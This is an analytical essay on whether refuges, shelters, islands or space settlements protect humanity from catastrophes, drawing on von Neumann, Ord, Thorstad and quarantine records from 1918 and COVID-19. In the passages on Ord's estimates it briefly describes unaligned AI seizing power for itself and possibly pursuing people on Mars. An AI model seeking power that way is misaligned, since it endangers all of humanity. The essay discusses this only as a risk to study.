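# Escaping dangerous technology through refuges, or adapting to it

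## What it would mean to escape a technology

Escaping a dangerous technology means putting some people far enough out of its reach that they would survive if it killed or ruined everyone else. They might live in a sealed shelter, on a remote island or in a settlement on Mars. The technologies in question include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A rival approach leaves people where they are and tries to influence which technologies are developed, and to reorganize society so that those technologies do less damage. The two approaches can be combined. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes the entrepreneur Elon Musk as having a Plan A, which includes safer AI and clean energy, and a Plan B, a Mars colony of a million people in case Plan A fails.

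### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition needs both parts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with extinction alone and finds that even this part needs two corrections. First, humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Second, the survival of Homo sapiens as a species isn't what matters, because nothing terrible would have happened if it evolved into something else with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. Physical location has no moral importance in itself either, so it would not be an existential catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable while people lived equally good lives elsewhere. A settlement off Earth could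 therefore, in principle, count as a rescue of humanity and not merely of the settlers.

Even the repaired definition leaves out cases that seem about as bad, and Greaves gives three. In the first, a nuclear war or a pandemic reduces humanity to a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. In the third, extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support.

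A refuge is a place prepared or chosen so that the people in it survive a catastrophe that kills or ruins most others. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses the word slightly more narrowly, for places designed to help people survive and then recover. The wider sense is useful because several good candidates exist for other reasons. Beckstead's list includes American nuclear submarines, whose crews of more than 100 can stay underwater for over 90 days, and the Swiss communal bunkers, which hold food for four and a half months. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, set a much higher standard, with an ideal of complete independence from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space.

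A space lifeboat is a refuge away from Earth, meant as a reserve for humanity. *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) describes one in which a few thousand people in a hardened, self-sufficient colony keep existing knowledge alive until they are numerous enough to resume the advance of civilisation. The essay looks for lessons in Antarctic bases, the International Space Station and Biosphere 2 (an experiment in living inside a sealed ecosystem), but concedes that none of them quite fits. Turchin uses "escape" only for space and "hiding" for refuges on Earth. The two differ enormously in distance and price, but both assume that separation will protect people.

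Steering means influencing which technologies people develop, in what order, how fast and with what safeguards. Adaptation means changing society so that a technology already in use does less harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a causal chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Steering acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions to reduce warming and adapting to reduce what the remaining warming does to people. Road safety is another example of adaptation, since pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns while cars remained in use.

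Steering covers much more than prohibition. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) treat the timing of inventions as something policy can manage, and cite low-emission technologies as a case where it has. Stirling (2016) similarly argues that precaution does not have to mean a ban, because doubts about one path of innovation help to favour other paths.

Read strictly, the definition of adaptation would also include refuges, because a well-stocked shelter reduces the eventual damage without acting on the technology itself. But adaptation protects people who go on living alongside the technology, whereas a refuge protects only the few who are elsewhere.

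### Three aims that look alike

People want to get away for different reasons, and a place that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Most of the literature on refuges is about keeping humanity alive after a disaster. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how much technology the refuge contains. A Mars settlement would depend on machines more than any town on Earth does, and its founders would consider the eventual return of industry a success.

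Escaping a technology can also mean living without it. This succeeds if the technology is absent from daily life, whether or not a disaster ever comes. Beckstead mentions an estimate of more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples who prefer to be left alone and know how to live without modern infrastructure. He counts them among humanity's unintended refuges because their isolation might protect them from a disease that spreads through the connected world. Their isolation also leaves them vulnerable to diseases that most other people resist, if outsiders do arrive. But giving up a technology does not protect people from others' use of it, so a village without electricity is as exposed to fallout as its neighbours.

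Escape can also mean leaving a political order, in which case the main concern is who governs. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on whether space settlement lowers existential risk, predicts that some groups would settle new planets to get away from Earth's civilisation for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons.

A way of escaping a technology can serve one aim and fail others. A submerged nuclear submarine is an excellent refuge for a few months, but its crew still depend on nuclear technology and remain under military command throughout. The aims can also conflict. The survivors of a successful refuge go on to rebuild industry, which a community that had renounced industry would hope never to see.

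### Von Neumann: no room left to expand

All three aims assume that there is somewhere to go. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought that the world was running out of such places. His essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, remains the classic statement of the view that technology now operates on too large a scale for the space available on Earth.

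He starts with the Industrial Revolution, which in his account had a safety factor from the mid-eighteenth century on, because technical activity could always spread over more territory and political units could merge into larger ones. This expansion absorbed the tensions that the new machines created, but by the first half of the twentieth century it was reaching its limit.

Von Neumann thought that people mostly used faster transport and communication to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most undertakings take. Each improvement in speed therefore enlarged the area that a single operation affected, and that area cannot grow beyond the surface of the planet.

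He drew his evidence from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. After 1945 aircraft and communications alone might have made Russia too small as well, and nuclear weapons completed the process. He expected that any existing nation would soon be as fragile in war as a state the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

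He then looked ahead to 1980 and expected abundant nuclear energy, far-reaching automation and deliberate control of the climate. Climate control best illustrates his argument. A microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field would stop the ice from reflecting sunlight and melt it, at a cost comparable to that of building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic might then control the weather of temperate countries. He saw two general traits in such cases. The techniques that create the danger are useful, or closely related to useful ones, so power and danger grow together. The new technologies also tend to let people project effects "from any one to any other point on the earth", while each government still rules only part of it.

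Several of the forecasts were wrong. Energy did not become free, nobody controlled the climate by 1980, and the superpowers did not fight the war he feared. But the argument requires only that technology's reach grow while the available territory does not, and long-range missiles are enough to establish that.

Von Neumann begins by rejecting prohibition, for three reasons. First, the parts of technology and science are so closely connected that, in the long run, stopping the harmful ones would mean stopping all of them. Second, a ban would have to last and to hold everywhere, because whoever broke it could gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts, and then the ban would not be what saved them. Third, and most important in his view, prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial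 age, and people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

The first reason supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. He bases it on the experience of military secrecy, which keeps dangerous knowledge contained for perhaps five years, and he expects that a separation of harmful from useful research would break down within ten. That would defeat a permanent ban but might not defeat steering, because a delay of several years could be valuable if people used it to build defences. This is the idea behind differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The point about enforcement is harder to answer, since delay also requires rivals to hold back.

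He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that it would happen. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. He thought the practical case against war was now stronger than ever, but people had believed the same before earlier wars and had fought them anyway. That left a long sequence of "small, correct decisions", with new political forms to be worked out along the way. He offers no test for which decisions are correct, and names only the qualities people would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

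Von Neumann's limit is the size of the Earth, and he does not discuss leaving it. A defender of space lifeboats can therefore accept nearly everything he wrote and reply that Mars lies outside that limit. Whether the reply works depends on what the extra room is for. In the essay, room let growing industries and states expand without colliding, and a few thousand people on Mars would not do that for the billions on Earth. A lifeboat only needs to be far enough away that a disaster on Earth does not reach it, and space may well provide that distance for some disasters. But von Neumann also described how greater speed extends the reach of technology. There is no obvious reason for this to stop at the top of the atmosphere, since the ships that could found a settlement could also carry a weapon to it.

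### The escape argument in five premises

Gottlieb, a philosopher, puts the hopeful view in one sentence: large-scale, self-sufficient space colonisation is a plausible means of efficiently reducing existential risk. Gottlieb (2022) packs at least two claims into those words, one about self-sufficiency and one about efficiency. A full argument for escape, on Earth or off it, needs five:

1. The harm does not reach the refuge.
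2. The refuge can live and recover alone.
3. The refuge does not recreate the danger.
4. Building the refuge does not add comparable dangers.
5. The refuge is worth its cost beside prevention.

The list extends an earlier one by Beckstead, who describes a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when others could not. He finds many ways this could fail. A hostile AI or runaway self-replicating machines would probably destroy the refuge too. If the environment were damaged for ages, the survivors would have nothing to come out to. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave so many people alive that a refuge would make no difference to recovery, so it wouldn't be worth its cost.

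The third premise has no counterpart in Beckstead's list, and it is hard to reconcile with the second. Baum and colleagues recommend that a refuge keep seeds, tools and libraries so that its people can restore civilisation. A library good enough for that purpose would also hold much of the science behind the original disaster, so survivors who were better at recovering would face the same danger again sooner.

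The fourth and fifth premises concern the project as a whole. Turchin proposes comparing plans for preventing catastrophe by their chance of success, the new global risks they create, and the other plans they crowd out. Space stations, for instance, could lead to space weapons. Baum and colleagues accept that refuges in space can be very expensive and suggest adding them to missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce.

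The first three premises must all hold, which makes the argument more fragile than any one of them looks. Suppose, for illustration, that the refuge has a 70 per cent chance of escaping the harm, a 70 per cent chance of recovering if it escapes, and a 70 per cent chance of not repeating the disaster if it recovers. The chance that it does its job is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Its net benefit is that figure multiplied by the chance that nobody outside would have recovered anyway, minus any risk that building it added. A result well below 34 per cent might still justify the expense, given what is at stake. Each of these numbers depends on the disaster, so a refuge worth building against one technology may be useless against another.

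### Why tyranny needs a separate judgement

The premises fit extinction most naturally, because a refuge protects people while they wait for a danger to pass. Survivors can emerge once an epidemic ends or dust settles from the sky. A world dictatorship designed to last would not pass in this way, and its rulers may search for those who left. Beckstead leaves totalitarian regimes out of his analysis, partly because refuges would be of limited use against them.

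Success also means something different under a permanent tyranny than after a disaster that would otherwise have ended the species. After such a disaster, a few hundred survivors may be enough, since their descendants can repopulate the world. Under a tyranny the population is still there, and the loss is that people live badly. A free outpost of a thousand people would do little to reduce that loss unless it grew very large or helped bring down the regime, though it might do either. As Greaves observes, someone speaking shortly after a global takeover could not know whether it was permanent, and a society beyond the regime's control is one reason it might not be. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* adds that a single tyranny would be harder to maintain across the distances of space, but also raises the possibility that a space colony would itself be oppressive.

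People also disagree about how bad extinction is. Someone who sums up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and expects most future lives to be good, will think early extinction an enormous loss. Greaves points out that the answer is less clear on other views, such as "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. People who hold these views are still likely to regard a technological dictatorship as a catastrophe. They may therefore value a small chance of undoing a permanent tyranny far more than a shelter that brings a few hundred people through the end of the world.

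## Why a second settlement would lower the risk, and by how much

The escape argument assumes that the harm does not reach the refuge. People usually defend this assumption by saying that one large enough disaster could end humanity while it lives on a single planet, whereas two settlements would both have to fail. They have argued this way for decades about very different disasters, and a second settlement helps far more against some of these than against others.

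### What the advocates feared

Louis Halle, a former American diplomat, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that colonies in space would keep humanity safe in a global nuclear war. Many space enthusiasts of the time worried at least as much about scarcity. The Club of Rome had predicted that people would exhaust the Earth's resources, and the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in orbit, replied that the solar system had plenty more. According to The Space Review, such groups also saw space as an answer to nuclear war, and their sense of crisis helped lead to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Relieving scarcity would require moving whole industries off the planet, but a self-sufficient colony would be enough for humanity to survive a nuclear war.

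The phrase "time of perils" in the title of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan imagined many civilisations discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves, and then either limiting the use of that power or perishing. He concluded that every survivor must take to space "for the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive". There he was referring to the danger from asteroids and comets, which eventually threaten every planet. He expected restraint, rather than spaceflight, to deal with dangerous technology.

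In *Nature* in 1993, the astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how long humanity will last by assuming that people today are not observing it at a special moment in its history. If so, there is a 95 per cent chance that the present falls within the middle 95 per cent of humanity's lifetime, and the time remaining is between one thirty-ninth of the time already past and thirty-nine times as much. For a species about 200,000 years old, the range is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Gott urged people to settle space to improve humanity's chances of survival, and to do it soon, because by the same reasoning a space programme only a few decades old might not last. His calculation uses no information about hazards, so it does not show whether a second planet would share them.

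The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2001 that he doubted humanity would survive another thousand years without spreading into space. He worried most about biology, because nuclear weapons need large facilities but someone can alter a virus in a small laboratory. By 2006 his list also included nuclear war, sudden global warming and dangers nobody had thought of yet. Elon Musk's 2017 paper in the journal *New Space* is vaguer. He expects an extinction event eventually but says he has no immediate doomsday prophecy. Most advocates think on a similarly long timescale. A supporter of space settlement, writing in *Critique of A City on Mars*, knows of nobody except Musk who seriously proposes a "backup" in the short term, and suspects that even Musk doesn't believe his own numbers.

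### The common-cause formula

An asteroid that hits Earth does not hit Mars. A virus might travel there on a supply ship. To see how much this matters, suppose that each century there is a chance *c* of a common-cause disaster, one that strikes every settlement at once. If no such disaster happens, each settlement still has a chance *l* of perishing from some local cause. With *n* equal and independent settlements, the chance that humanity loses all of them in a century is

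c + (1 − c)lⁿ

The first term is the risk of a common disaster, which no number of settlements can prevent. The second term covers centuries without such a disaster, when all *n* settlements would have to fail separately, so the local risk is raised to the power *n*.

Suppose the risk on one planet is 1 in 6 per century, or 16.7 per cent. If 10 points of that are common-cause, the local risk is about 7.4 per cent. Adding a second settlement as robust as Earth squares the local risk, which almost removes it, and the total falls to 10.5 per cent. If only 1 point is common-cause, the local risk is about 15.8 per cent, and the second settlement reduces the total to 3.5 per cent.

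However, no early colony would be as robust as Earth. If the second settlement has a 50% chance of failing on its own within the century, it removes only half of the local part of the risk.

| Settlements | Risk per century if c is 10% | Risk per century if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Earth and a settlement with an even chance of failing by itself | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Two as robust as Earth | 10.5% | 3.5% |
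| Three as robust as Earth | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Any number, however large | at least 10% | at least 1% |

Let *R* be the risk with Earth alone, *c* the part of that risk from disasters that would destroy both settlements, and *q* the chance that the new settlement fails by itself. The risk with both settlements is then *c* + *q*(*R* − *c*). A perfect refuge, with *q* = 0, would lower the risk by *R* − *c*, which is the most any refuge could achieve. Better greenhouses on Mars might lower *q*, but that matters little if *c* makes up nearly all of *R*.

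The formula overstates the benefit of a second settlement in some ways. It counts humanity as safe if any settlement is left, but a colony that still needed supplies from Earth would die out soon after Earth did. It also holds *c* fixed, although each new settlement adds another place where a common disaster could begin.

### Ord's estimates

Estimating *c* requires the chance of each disaster and some idea of how far it would spread. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. *Security Among the Stars?*, a short passage in the book, discusses space settlement. Ord accepts there that humanity could survive indefinitely with enough settlements if disasters were independent, but says that many are not. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more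 likely to affect one planet if they affect another. He thinks a few risks are almost completely shared between planets, and names artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does not share human aims, and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space itself that would destroy everything it reached.

The table below lists his estimates alongside a rough judgement of how far two planets would share each hazard. These judgements follow Ord and Thorstad where they take a view.

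| Hazard | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Would two planets share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards such as impacts and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | Hardly |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Hardly |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Hardly |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | In part |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | In part |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | In part |
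| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Almost completely |
| Other human-made hazards, including dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | Depends on the hazard |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 | Unknown |
| All together | 1 in 6 | |

On these figures, the dangers that Halle and Sagan had in mind (natural hazards, climate change, other environmental damage, nuclear war and natural pandemics) add up to 0.32 per cent, about a fiftieth of the total risk. A settlement that escaped all of these dangers but no others would lower the risk from 16.7 per cent to a little over 16.3 per cent.

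Engineered disease, which worried Hawking, matters much more. Suppose a pathogen able to destroy Earth's population had an even chance of reaching Mars too. Half of Ord's 1 in 30 risk would then be common-cause and half local, so the settlement could remove up to 1.7 percentage points, more than five times the reduction from all the smaller hazards combined. If Ord's numbers are right, protection from engineered disease is a much better reason to settle Mars than protection from asteroids.

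If Ord is right that distance would give almost no protection against unaligned AI, that risk alone puts *c* at about 10 per cent, as in the less favourable column of the worked example. If half of the risk from engineered pandemics, other human-made hazards and unforeseen ones also struck both planets, *c* would be about 14 per cent, and a second settlement as robust as Earth would lower the total risk from 16.7 to about 14 per cent. Someone who thinks Ord overestimates the risk from AI will get a lower *c* and a better case for settling Mars, but also a lower total risk.

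These numbers are all estimates, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, calls even that margin surprisingly narrow and says that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may remain appropriate after years of work. It also points out that "unaligned AI" could include a system that seizes power for itself, one that makes catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, and one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. A system seeking power for itself may have reason to pursue people on Mars, whereas one that wrecks Earth by mistake may not. If Ord's 1 in 10 includes both, it should not all go into *c*.

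In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst pathway and scientists had narrowed their range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Doubling the concentration now seemed likely to bring 2.5°C to 4°C of warming, compared with an earlier range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk had come from the high end. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was close to expiring, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. For pandemics and AI he found many changes but no clear overall direction. He gave no new figures, saying that none had moved far,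 and in a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the total risk at roughly one in six.

These revisions barely change the case for a second settlement. The two risks whose direction of change he was sure of started at 1 in 1,000 each, so even doubling the nuclear risk would add only a tenth of a percentage point.

### Replacing settlements that die

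The formula covers one century and starts with every settlement alive. Over longer periods, the chance of survival depends heavily on whether survivors replace the settlements that die. Suppose again that *c* is 1 per cent and that the one-planet risk is 1 in 6. Earth alone has about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries. With two equal settlements that never replace each other, the chance that at least one lasts is about 29 per cent. If the survivor always rebuilds the lost one before the next century begins, the chance rises to about 70 per cent.

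Some butterflies live this way, in small groups in separate meadows, where a storm or a disease in the plants they feed on can wipe out any one group. With no movement between meadows, the species would disappear one group at a time. But the wind occasionally carries a butterfly from a living group to an empty meadow, and if this happens often enough, the species lasts even though every group eventually dies. Human history has been rather similar, with some regional societies collapsing while others carried on.

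In a birth-death model, each living settlement founds or refounds others at an average rate *b* per century and dies at a rate *d*. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the network eventually dies out, however many settlements it starts with. If *b* is greater, the chance that a network starting with *k* settlements dies out is (d/b)ᵏ. When *b* is twice *d*, a network that starts with one settlement has a 50 per cent chance of never dying out, and one that starts with five has a 97 per cent chance.

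This version assumes that there are always new sites to settle. If the number of sites is fixed, even a healthy network will eventually lose all its settlements to a run of bad luck, although the expected time until this happens grows very quickly as sites are added. In his manuscript *Grand Futures*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, uses a birth-death model to show that a civilisation with many settlements could last for an extremely long time even if none of them is safe on its own.

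Sandberg's model treats the risks as fully independent, so it omits *c*, the chance of a common-cause disaster. Including *c* limits the average survival time, no matter how quickly a lost settlement is resettled. If common-cause disasters have a 1 per cent chance per century, the average wait for one is 100 centuries; at 10 per cent, it is ten.

Resettlement also makes it harder to keep the settlements independent. Survivors can repopulate a dead world only if ships travel between the two, and ships can carry infections and soldiers. In something like 100 billion years, regions of the universe will have drifted so far apart that nothing can pass between them, which will stop disasters from spreading but also make help impossible. Any useful arrangement needs some contact, but less than regular traffic, perhaps rare voyages with long quarantines. Nobody knows whether a young colony could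 live with so little contact.

### Thorstad's doubt

Thorstad asks whether settling space would lower existential risk enough for humanity to have a very long future. He addresses people who believe both that this risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value because so many people could live later.

He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and nearly a thousand at 0.1 per cent. A higher risk therefore makes the expected future shorter and worth less effort to save. In this model, cutting the current century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the initial risk.

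In this model, Earth alone, with a risk of 1 in 6, has an expected future of five centuries. Under the common-cause formula, two equal settlements, maintained permanently, would raise that to about 8.5 centuries if *c* is 10 per cent and about 28 if *c* is 1 per cent. Even an unlimited number of settlements could not raise it above 9 and 99 centuries respectively, which is far short of millions of years.

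Believers in an enormous future can escape this result by supposing that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis: risk stays high for a while and then drops to a low level for good. He shows that the drop must be large and come soon. If the perilous period lasts two centuries at 20 per cent risk each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life when the later risk is 0.01 per cent per century, but only 1.6 centuries when it is 1 per cent. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the 160 falls to 3. The later risk can never be lower than the common-cause risk, *c*, so settlement could support the hypothesis only if *c* soon fell to something like 0.01 per cent per century.

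Thorstad thinks this unlikely. He grants that other planets would protect people from impacts and supervolcanoes, and perhaps from climate change, but points out that by Ord's own estimates most of the danger comes from engineered disease and AI. He finds it hard to believe that a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could not get it to another planet in the solar system. He accepts the astronomer Milan Ćirković's argument that the light-years between stars might give people years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another star system. But settling other star systems would take many millennia, and at a risk of 1 in 6 per century humanity has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting even two thousand years.

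A reader who reposted Ord's passage on an online forum objected to its claim that the argument for many settlements applies only to independent risks. The reader wrote that the argument still applies, to a lesser degree, when the risks are partly shared, and that another planet would surely give some protection from tyranny. The formula supports this, since every disaster adds something to R − c unless it is certain to destroy the second settlement too.

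*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, adds that many settlements might fall but only a few need to survive, and that some would deliberately cut off contact to protect themselves. Distance could also remove reasons to fight, as with Bolivia and Bhutan, which have too few dealings to quarrel over. Suppose that a pathogen that destroyed Earth had an even chance of reaching each of nine other settlements, independently of the rest. All nine would fall in only one case in 512. But this result depends on the settlements being different. If all of them trade with Earth or run the same computer systems, whatever lets the disaster into one will probably let it into the others, and the ninth settlement adds almost no protection. Founding nine settlements that could each survive alone would also take a long time, and Earth would face the full risk in the meantime.

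Thorstad and his critics are partly answering different questions. He is right that a few settlements in the solar system would probably not make the long-run risk tiny. They could still be useful, since a fall from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent would be a large change in the chance of extinction this century. But his model affects how much that change is worth. A review of Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* in The Space Review claims that settlements would turn most of the near-term threats it examines from existential to catastrophic. The people on Earth would still die in such a catastrophe, so nearly all the benefit would go to later generations, and there would be fewer of them if common-cause risk stayed high. Lowering *c* would therefore also make a second settlement more valuable, because its survivors could expect a longer future.

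The second settlement does not have to be on Mars, because the formula depends only on how likely the settlement is to share Earth's disasters and how likely it is to fail by itself. In *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, Nick D and Rob S (2019) began on opposite sides, one favoring colonies off Earth and the other sealed shelters on it. They ended up agreeing that an off-world colony would add only a little protection, chiefly against asteroid strikes and direct nuclear attack, and that it would cost much more than shelters and have more ways to fail. If good shelters already existed on Earth, a Mars colony would add protection only against disasters that destroyed all of them and spared Mars.

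## Islands and shelters against pandemics and nuclear winter

Governments tried to keep pandemics out of whole islands in 1918 and 2020, and the results can be used to test the first premise of the escape argument, that the harm does not reach the refuge. For nuclear winter and engineered disease, there are only models and designs.

### The two Samoas in 1918

In 1918 the United States governed the eastern islands of Samoa, and New Zealand occupied the western ones. As the deadly second wave of influenza crossed the Pacific, the American governor imposed a quarantine. From 23 November, everyone who arrived by ship had to spend five days under observation before landing. Influenza did not reach American Samoa until 1920, when officials recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000.

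Western Samoa had no maritime quarantine and lost 19 to 22 per cent of its people, the worst death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic, according to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008). *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic*, a study of Malta, puts Western Samoa's death toll at about 8,400. If American Samoa had lost the same share, 1,500 to 1,800 of its people would have died.

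McLeod and colleagues looked for border rules across the South Pacific and found information for 11 of its 25 jurisdictions. Four had a strict quarantine, in which officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting anyone ashore. The table shows those four beside four others.

| Jurisdiction | Rule for arriving ships | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
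| American Samoa | 5 days for everyone | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | 7 days for everyone | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | 7 days for everyone | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | 7 days, which Australia imposed on ships leaving its ports | July 1921 | under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | About October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Passengers without symptoms could land | 1918 | 52 |
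| Tahiti | Passengers without symptoms could land | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 1918 | 220 |

Border rules can't explain all of the differences in death rates between islands. New Zealand did almost nothing at its ports and still lost a far smaller share of its people than Fiji, which tried to keep the virus out. Poverty, crowding and immunity from earlier infections probably all mattered, but the surviving records are too sparse to separate their effects. The two Samoas make the best comparison because they were neighbours, but some of the gap between them arose because Western Samoa was short of food and medical help after the virus arrived.

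The islands that stayed free of influenza for longer did so because somebody stopped the ships. Remoteness alone is a poor explanation, since ships carried the virus almost everywhere in the South Pacific. McLeod and colleagues could find only two places with no reported arrival between 1918 and 1922, the outlying Fijian island groups of Lau and Yasawa.

### Quarantines that came late or leaked

Most of the countries that tried to quarantine ships in 1918 failed to keep the pandemic out. According to *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from that pandemic, either the virus was already ashore when the rules began or infected people got through before they felt ill. Fiji and Tahiti had policies that let in people who did not feel ill.

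Alaska's territorial government knew by early October 1918 that influenza was coming, which gave it time to prepare. But a health officer ended the quarantine of a steamship's passengers early because none of them had symptoms, and Cape Nome then had the first death, according to *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (2025). People can pass influenza on for a day or two before they feel ill. The Alaskan town of Douglas kept the disease out until early December. When it lifted its quarantine, a few cases followed, but not many deaths. Quarantine also worked on Yerba Buena, an island off San Francisco, and in parts of Iceland, according to *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations*.

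Slow travel helped islands keep pandemics out. A ship was often at sea so long that any outbreak on board ended before it reached port, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* points out, and officials could make the ship anchor offshore while they took everyone's temperature. An airliner lands within hours, when an infected passenger may still feel well. By 2009 airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concludes that timely quarantine had become unrealistic for most of them.

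Like the uncontacted peoples on Beckstead's list, islanders who escape a disease have no immunity to it, so an outbreak can be severe if the disease reaches them later.

### Closed borders in COVID-19

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 countries over 2020 and 2021. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, because official counts miss many victims. All 12 countries in the Oceania group at some point banned arrivals from everywhere or closed their borders completely, for a median of 768 days.

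During the COVID-19 pandemic, island countries had 64.8 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 194.3 elsewhere. Five governments, those of Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, had an explicit policy of keeping the virus out and stamping out any outbreak that got in. These places averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal. Stamping out outbreaks mattered as much as keeping the virus out, because hotel quarantine in Australia and New Zealand failed several times and both countries had to use testing and lockdowns to contain the virus that escaped.

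Among islands that closed completely, longer closures were associated with fewer deaths, while in countries with land borders the length of closure made no clear difference. This fits the idea that water makes a border easier to control. But when Boyd and colleagues added a measure of government corruption, which was available for 19 of the islands, the length of closure was no longer statistically significant, and in one version of the analysis low corruption predicted low mortality instead. Less corrupt governments may have handled the pandemic better in general. The nine islands that never closed completely also did well, at 27.5 excess deaths per 100,000, and at least two of them, Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda, put arriving travellers into quarantine facilities. A total ban on arrivals was therefore one way to protect an island, but perhaps not the best.

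The strategy did not strictly need an island either. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) studied two mainland cases, Western Australia and China. By 18 January 2022 Western Australia had recorded about 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales, which had opened up the month before. Western Australia kept exporting iron ore throughout, and it was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20. China has land borders with 14 countries, and the pandemic began there. Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges because goods and some people still cross the border, unlike "closed" refuges, which allow no contact at all.

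Reopening went well in some places and badly in others. New Zealand ended its ban in late February 2022, but it had avoided so many deaths by then that its total since the start of the pandemic stayed below normal until April 2023. In Taiwan, the total rose above normal in June 2022, a few months before the last quarantine rules ended. Western Australia opened on 2 March 2022, after the more infectious Omicron variant had begun to spread there. China tried to keep its restrictions. Hong Kong had a surge with many deaths that spring, and Shanghai's lockdown was strict enough to cause food shortages.

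### What the delay was for

Nearly all the benefit of closing an island's border to a disease comes from what changes while the border is closed, such as the arrival of a vaccine. Suppose an island has a million people, 60 per cent of them will be infected whenever the border opens, and the disease kills 1 per cent of those infected. Then 6,000 people will die after the border opens, and keeping it closed for two years only postpones their deaths. If a vaccine arrives during those two years and cuts the death rate among the infected to 0.1 per cent, 600 people will die instead.

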